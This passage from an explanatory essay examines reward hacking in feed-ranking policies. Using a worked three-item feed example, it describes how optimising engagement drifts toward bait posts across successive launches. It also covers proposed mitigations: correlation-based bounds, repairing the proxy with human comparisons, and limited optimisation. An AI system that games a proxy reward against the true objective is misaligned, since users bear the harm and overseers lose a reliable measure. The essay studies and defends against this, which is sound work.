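Many ranking systems simply show the posts with the highest scores, so for a given user at a given moment, each post's probability of being shown is either 1 or 0. Almost any candidate would then violate the requirement by showing a post that the deployed policy would not have shown. To avoid this, a platform can randomise part of the feed, or it can apply the bounds to broad categories such as news, which requires assuming that the candidate won't pick worse posts within each category. Either way, creators can invalidate the guarantee by changing what they post.

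In the simulations, the researchers also had to estimate how often each policy reached each situation. They trained a network to tell the two policies apart and used its output as the ratio *c*/*d*. Liu and colleagues found that this network was trained too little in the earlier experiments, and that the resulting policy still reached situations the original never did. More training made this much less common, but they describe reliably detecting rare situations as an open problem.

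### A guarantee for one launch

After a launch, the candidate becomes the deployed policy, and the correlation has to be measured again. Suppose the example's platform skips this and applies the same formula four times, using the latest shares and average engagement each time:

| Launches so far | Engagement | True value | Share of bait | Correlation under the current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
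| 0 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.0% | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1.63 | 1.50 | 1.9% | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.51 | 3.5% | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1.90 | 1.46 | 6.3% | −0.54 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.29 | 11.0% | −0.75 |

Every launch raises engagement, and the first two also raise true value. After the second launch, bait is common enough to reverse the relationship between engagement and true value, so engagement is no longer a correlated proxy. The third launch therefore lowers true value, but this isn't reward hacking relative to the policy it replaced, because the definition covers only correlated proxies. The fourth launch takes true value below its original level, which is reward hacking relative to the original policy.

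The platform would have done better to keep the original policy as its reference. If it had calculated all four shifts from the original shares and added them up, instead of applying each shift on top of the last, bait would have reached 4.6% and true value would have risen to 1.64, with a guarantee. A holdout on the original policy could provide the data for this, although the guarantee would still depend on posts keeping the same value over time.

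### Repairing the proxy

The bounds leave the proxy unchanged and limit how far a company can follow it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, try to correct the proxy instead. They train a policy on the current proxy, then ask people to compare examples of that policy's behaviour with examples from a reference policy, such as the deployed one. They train a neural network on the answers to learn a correction, add the correction to the proxy, and repeat the process.

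The training objective pushes the network to leave both scores unchanged when the proxy already ranks a pair of behaviours the way people do. When the proxy ranks them the wrong way round, the objective favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. The researchers chose this because in most known cases of reward hacking, the proxy scores something too highly.

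In the three-item feed, optimising engagement first produces a feed of pure bait. People then compare it with the deployed feed. The method assumes that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(value of A − value of B))

which means that nearly 99% of them would prefer the deployed feed, with its advantage of 4.45. The network would lower the score of bait. Once that score is below 2, the best feed under the corrected proxy is all news, which 63% of people would prefer to the deployed feed. A few direct questions about bait can therefore lead to the best feed, which neither bound could guarantee to be an improvement.

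This method also guarantees that if the policy is the same in two successive rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes, among other things, that people answer without error, that they judge each example by how far its choices fell short of the best available ones, and that they compare every pair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say the assumption about how people judge examples is a strong one, and a feed has far too many possible sessions for anyone to compare all pairs.

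In four of the environments above (all except the chatbot), the repaired proxy led to a policy that outperformed the reference. The method matched or beat every alternative, including the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. But a computer generated the preferences from the true objective, with some random errors, rather than people supplying them. In the glucose simulation, training for much longer on the repaired proxy eventually made results worse again.

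For a social media company, the main difficulty is collecting the comparisons. Somebody has to look at the feed of pure bait before the method can detect that people dislike it. Paid volunteers could do this with less harm than ordinary users in a live test, though they may not react to a sample as they would to their own feed after a month. Estimating a correlation across the whole feed also requires feedback from people, and that feedback may be better used on the posts where the proxy is most likely to be wrong.

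### Optimising a little

Another option is to keep the flawed proxy but optimise it less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a result for very capable AI agents called Goldilocks' Law. It states that however little information about the true objective a designer can convey, some proxy, optimised to a limited degree, does better than the present level of performance, which the paper calls contemporary value.

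Their policy maximises λ × proxy minus the KL divergence from a starting policy, where λ sets how hard it optimises. If the three-item feed's deployed policy is the starting point, each new share is proportional to

old share × e^(λ × engagement)

True value rises from 1.45 to a peak of about 1.475 when λ is near 0.3. It falls below 1.45 again once λ passes 0.59, and approaches −3 as λ grows. The range of λ that helps is narrow, and engagement keeps rising as λ grows, so the platform can't tell from engagement data where to stop.

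The theorem doesn't help to find that point. It establishes that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it doesn't identify either or show that every proxy has a suitable λ. "Contemporary value" is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because it is formally the best expected result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the true objective. A deployed feed reflects years of data about both, so the theorem doesn't establish that limited optimisation would improve on such a feed.

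### If the deployed policy is harmful

Laidlaw and colleagues justify their threshold by arguing that if optimising a proxy gives a worse result than the deployed policy, the designer may as well keep the deployed policy. This is sensible for choosing between the two. But if not using the feed has a value of zero and the deployed policy's true mean is −1, a candidate with a guaranteed gain of 0.05 would still leave users worse off than with no feed.

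Their own results show part of the problem. They prove that if the deployed policy is nearly the best possible, a policy guaranteed to improve on it is too. They have no such result for a poor deployed policy, and the penalty for moving away from it makes any large change, even a good one, harder to justify.

Measuring *M* lets a company or regulator require an absolute minimum as well as an improvement. The threshold could also be set by the performance of another policy the company has tested, such as a chronological feed. Neither standard comes from the mathematics, so someone has to decide what level of true value is acceptable.

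A large gain can sometimes be guaranteed even from a bad starting point. Suppose the deployed feed were 80% bait, 10% friends' posts and 10% news. Its mean true value would be −2.1. Engagement would have a correlation of −0.94 with true value, so the company could use low engagement as its proxy. Shifting each category's share of the feed in proportion to that proxy until no bait remained would give a feed of 60% friends' posts and 40% news, with a guaranteed value of 1.4.

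That works because the harmful policy still showed some good posts and the company measured the correlation instead of assuming it was positive. If the feed had shown only bait, the company would have had no data on anything better. The repair method depends less on a good reference policy, since it needs one only as a useful contrast. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

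The objection is therefore strongest when a company treats "no worse than what we have" as a sufficient reason to launch. Making it a minimum requirement for each launch is useful even if the deployed policy is bad, because it prevents further losses.
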